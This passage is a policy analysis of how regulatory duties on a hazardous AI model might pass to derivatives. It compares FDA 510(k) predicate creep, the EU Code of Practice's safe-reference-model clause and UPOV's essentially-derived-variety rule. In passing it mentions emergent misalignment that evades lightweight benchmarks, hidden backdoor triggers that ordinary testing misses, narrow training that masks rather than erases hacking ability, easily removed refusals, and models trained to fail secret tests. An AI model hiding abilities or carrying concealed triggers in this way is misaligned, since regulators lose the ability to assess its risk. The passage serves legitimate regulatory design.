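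Researchers call this "predicate creep". In *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process*, Lefkovich and Rothenberg (2023) looked for it in the ancestry of the da Vinci Si surgical robot and found 50 devices in 15 of the FDA's product categories, including freezing probes, ultrasonic scalpels and a device classed as an operating table. They also cite a study of robotic surgery systems in which only 7.3 per cent of clearances came with clinical data and 27.9 per cent with no supporting data. These findings do not show that the robot is unsafe, and Lefkovich and Rothenberg accept that laboratory testing usually controls the risk from small changes.

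The records needed to check such a chain may be incomplete, as they are for E. *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes* traced 77 meshes through 771 links, but could go no further where the public files did not name a predicate.

The FDA considered publicising devices that relied on predicates more than ten years old. It dropped the idea after public comments, because an old implant may have the longest safety record, while recent software may have better security. Its 2023 draft guidance instead advises manufacturers to prefer predicates that were cleared using well-established methods, performed as expected, and have no unresolved safety problems or design-related recalls. But the statute bars a predicate only if the FDA removed the device from the market or a court found it adulterated or misbranded, so a manufacturer can still cite a device that its maker recalled voluntarily.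 *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* lists the guidance, which was not yet final, as "under construction".

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* reports that nearly all AI-enabled devices in American clinics were cleared through 510(k), which requires no prospective testing on people.

### Relying on an earlier model's assessment

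The EU has a similar shortcut for AI models with systemic risk. Their providers can sign a voluntary code to help show that they comply with the AI Act. The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues, 2025) requires less work from a provider if its new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a "safe reference model".

A reference model must meet three conditions:

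- It has passed the Code's full risk assessment and the EU's AI Office has received the report, or it was on the market before the Code came out in July 2025.
- The provider knows enough about its design, abilities, tendencies and safeguards.
- The provider has no other reasonable grounds to think that its risks are unacceptable.

The provider then compares the new model with the reference, separately for each systemic risk, such as large cyberattacks:

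- It must foresee no materially different way for the new model to cause that harm.
- The new model must score no higher on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin or minor gains that add no material risk.
- The provider must know of no difference, and have no other reason, that would lead it to expect a material increase in risk.

A provider whose model qualifies does not have to bring in outside evaluators before release, give them free access afterwards or publish a summary of its safety report. If the model qualifies for every risk, the provider can also skip the updates that the Code requires every six months for its most capable models. The provider must still justify the comparison in its report to the AI Office.

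The new model does not have to descend from the reference model. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, gives the example of a company that trains three sizes of model together and shows that the largest is safe. An earlier draft of the Code may have put more weight on descent. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, publishes templates for companies' safety frameworks. What appears to be its older template has a section called "Safely derived models", which was renamed "Similarly safe or safer models" in the August 2025 version, written for the final Code.

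An outside developer would find the clause harder to use. The Code assumes that a provider knows a model well enough if the provider developed it or has all the information needed to assess it fully, including the weights. F's developer has B's weights but probably not B's training records.

The Code limits creep better than 510(k) does. Suppose each new model may score up to one point more than its reference on a hacking benchmark. If developers released ten models and compared each with the one before, the last could score nine points more than the first. If they compared every later model with the first, none could exceed it by more than one point. The Code seems to require the second method, because a reference must have passed the full assessment and a model that used the exemptions has skipped parts of it. But no provision explicitly bars such a model from becoming a reference.

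Like the devices from before 1976, models from before July 2025 can serve as references without a full assessment. The benchmark condition limits the risk, because an old model can only support the release of models that are no more capable. If a reference turns out to be unsafe, the provider has six months under the Code to find another reference or complete the work it skipped.

Two weaknesses remain. Because each risk is compared separately, a provider could apparently use one reference model for cyberattacks and another for biological weapons, much as the safety case for the ASR XL relied on several different hip implants. Lightweight benchmarks may also miss a change in behaviour. Emergent misalignment, for example, can make a model behave much worse while barely changing its capability scores. The provider would have to disclose such a change if it knew about it, but the exemption removes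 the outside evaluators who might have found it.

### Ways for a burden to end

A derivative needs a way to shed inherited duties that no longer fit it. Suppose a firm deletes most of B's weights and retrains the rest only to sort a hospital's letters by department, producing a model called T. If T can do nothing except name a department, it cannot help anyone attack a power grid, and applying B's duties to it serves no purpose.

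| Way out | Parallel | What happens to T | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-off by generation | The grandchild limit in the Law of Return | Stays covered, one step from B | Counts steps instead of changes |
| Loss of status by a decisive act | Rufeisen's change of religion | Freed, if deleting weights is such an act | Somebody may be able to reverse the act |
| No exit | A Jew who leaves Judaism remains a Jew under halakha | Stays covered permanently | Burdens harmless models |
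| Fresh examination | Premarket approval of a medical device | Freed if it passes | Expensive, and only as good as the tests |
| Waiver | The defence secretary's power under section 1532 | Keeps its status, but a hospital may use it | Depends on an official's discretion |

A cut-off by generation would cover T but exempt E, even though E may still have all of B's abilities. Requiring a decisive act is a better test if the developer can prove the act and nobody can easily undo it. Deleting weights might qualify, but training a model to refuse questions about hacking would not, because other people can easily remove the refusals.

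A rule that never lets a derivative shed its ancestor's status is the easiest to administer, and it is defensible for a ban based on fear of a hidden backdoor. If T sorted 10,000 randomly chosen letters without a mistake, testers could be 95 per cent confident that its error rate on such letters was below about 0.03 per cent. But they would have learned almost nothing about a trigger that never appeared in the letters.

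A fresh examination addresses the right question for covered status, and the developer who wants relief can pay for it, but the examination has to be demanding. Redberg, who was senior author on the hip study, told UCSF (2013) that even premarket approval does not always involve randomised trials.

A waiver suits a model whose safety depends on how people use it. An official could let a hospital use T to sort letters without deciding that T is harmless everywhere, and the permission would not pass to a model later built from T. The existing waiver under section 1532 is too narrow to cover such a case.

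A regulatory burden can also end because of changes outside the model. The Code of Practice drops its security requirements for a model that is less capable than at least one model anyone can download, presumably because thieves would gain little by stealing it.

### A double test from plant breeding

One rule in plant breeding is based on both descent and characteristics. The International Union for the Protection of New Varieties of Plants (UPOV) administers a treaty that gives breeders exclusive rights over new varieties. The treaty's 1991 version extends those rights to any variety "essentially derived" from a protected one. For example, a rival who finds a slightly different-coloured mutant of a protected rose needs the original breeder's permission to sell it as a new variety.

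A derived variety must be clearly distinguishable from the original, which the treaty calls the initial variety. It must also be "predominantly derived" from the initial variety and keep that variety's essential characteristics, except for differences that result from the act of derivation.

UPOV's non-binding *Explanatory Notes on Essentially Derived Varieties* (2023) describe a predominantly derived plant as one that keeps almost the whole genome of the initial variety. Plants with a single parent, such as mutants and gene-edited plants, qualify automatically. Those with several parents qualify only if the breeder selected for one parent's genome, for instance by crossing back to it repeatedly. Similarity alone does not prove descent, because breeders who work separately from the same stock can produce similar plants. Tests that compare AI models' answers have the same problem, because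 two developers who train on the same public text can produce models that answer similarly.

A derived variety can never be an initial variety. If a breeder derives a third rose from the mutant, the breeder of the first rose has rights over the third, but the breeder of the mutant has none. The newest plant is therefore always compared with the original, however long the chain. 510(k) lacks this safeguard. The restriction on derived varieties also ends when the original breeder's right expires. A similar clause for AI would lift an inherited ban on M once the government lifted its ban on X's supplier.

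### Applying the test to F and T

A legislature could apply the double test to AI models by replacing the genome with the model's weights, and the essential characteristics with the dangerous ability that made B covered. F has nearly all of B's weights and can probably still help someone attack a power grid, so it meets both parts and stays covered. D has none of B's weights, so it fails the first part even if it learned to hack from B's answers.

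The plant rule would work poorly for deciding which models to ban. Because X is itself derived from B, it could not be an initial variety, so its ban would never reach M. This limit makes sense when the aim is to find one owner to pay, but not when an army wants to keep out hidden flaws.

T has one parent, so it would count as predominantly derived even though most of B's weights are gone. On a plain reading of the 1991 text, T would not inherit B's status because it has lost the essential characteristic. Under the 2023 notes, however, derivation can result in any number of differences, and these may include essential characteristics. According to HortiDaily, breeders read the notes to mean that a predominantly derived variety still falls under the original breeder's right even if it differs in an essential characteristic.

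Lawmakers who borrow the test for AI should prefer the plain reading. Breeders want payment whenever someone builds on their work, whatever the result looks like. A safety law has no such reason to cover T once the danger is gone.

The regulator would need good evidence that T has lost the hacking ability, because narrow training can hide an ability without erasing it. A weight comparison could establish that T descends from B. Testers would then have to try to restore the ability, using as much retraining as a real attacker could do, and give an unrelated model of T's size the same retraining for comparison.

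Suppose B solves 60 of 100 hacking tasks and T solves none. After $5,000 of retraining, T solves 40 and the unrelated model solves 5. T evidently kept much of B's hacking ability, so it should stay covered. If both models instead solve about 5, T is no more useful to an attacker than any other small model, and the regulator can release it from B's duties.

Under UPOV's notes, once the original breeder supplies relevant information about descent or shared characteristics, the other breeder may have to prove that their variety is not essentially derived, for instance with its breeding history. A regulator could likewise show that T's weights match B's and leave T's developer to pay for the retraining test.

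### Would lawyers fight over "essential"?

Lawyers could argue for years about which characteristics of a model are essential, and plant law gives this objection some force. The diplomats who adopted the 1991 UPOV text immediately asked for guidelines, yet governments and breeders were still arguing about its meaning three decades later. The plant lawyer Overdijk writes in *EDV rules* that no one really knows whether the protection is meant to be broad or narrow. *Do New Breeding Techniques in Ornamentals and Fruits Lead to Essentially Derived Varieties?* (Krieger, De Keyser and De Riek, 2020) answers "It depends!", because national laws and courts differ. The acting head of the American plant variety office told Seed World that he wanted to know whether UPOV distinguishes essential characteristics from others.

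The seed industry's answer was to rely more on descent. APBREBES (2021), a network of civil society groups, reports that Spain objected to the proposed notes because they could change the spirit of the treaty and obstruct varieties with essential characteristics of their own. The industry replied that the revision would be fairer to breeders, give them more legal certainty, and restore the balance with companies that hold gene-editing patents. A similar rule for AI would also be clearer, but it would still cover T.

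A better reply is that an AI statute does not need the word "essential". UPOV has to cover every useful feature of every crop, from the shape of a plant to the oil in its seeds, and its notes say that essential characteristics "may evolve over time". A safety law can list the few abilities that justify the duties it imposes, such as attacking infrastructure or helping someone make a biological weapon.

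Developers could still dispute the pass mark and how much retraining testers should use. The regulator could settle both by publishing them in advance, but keep the test tasks secret so that nobody can train a model just to fail them.
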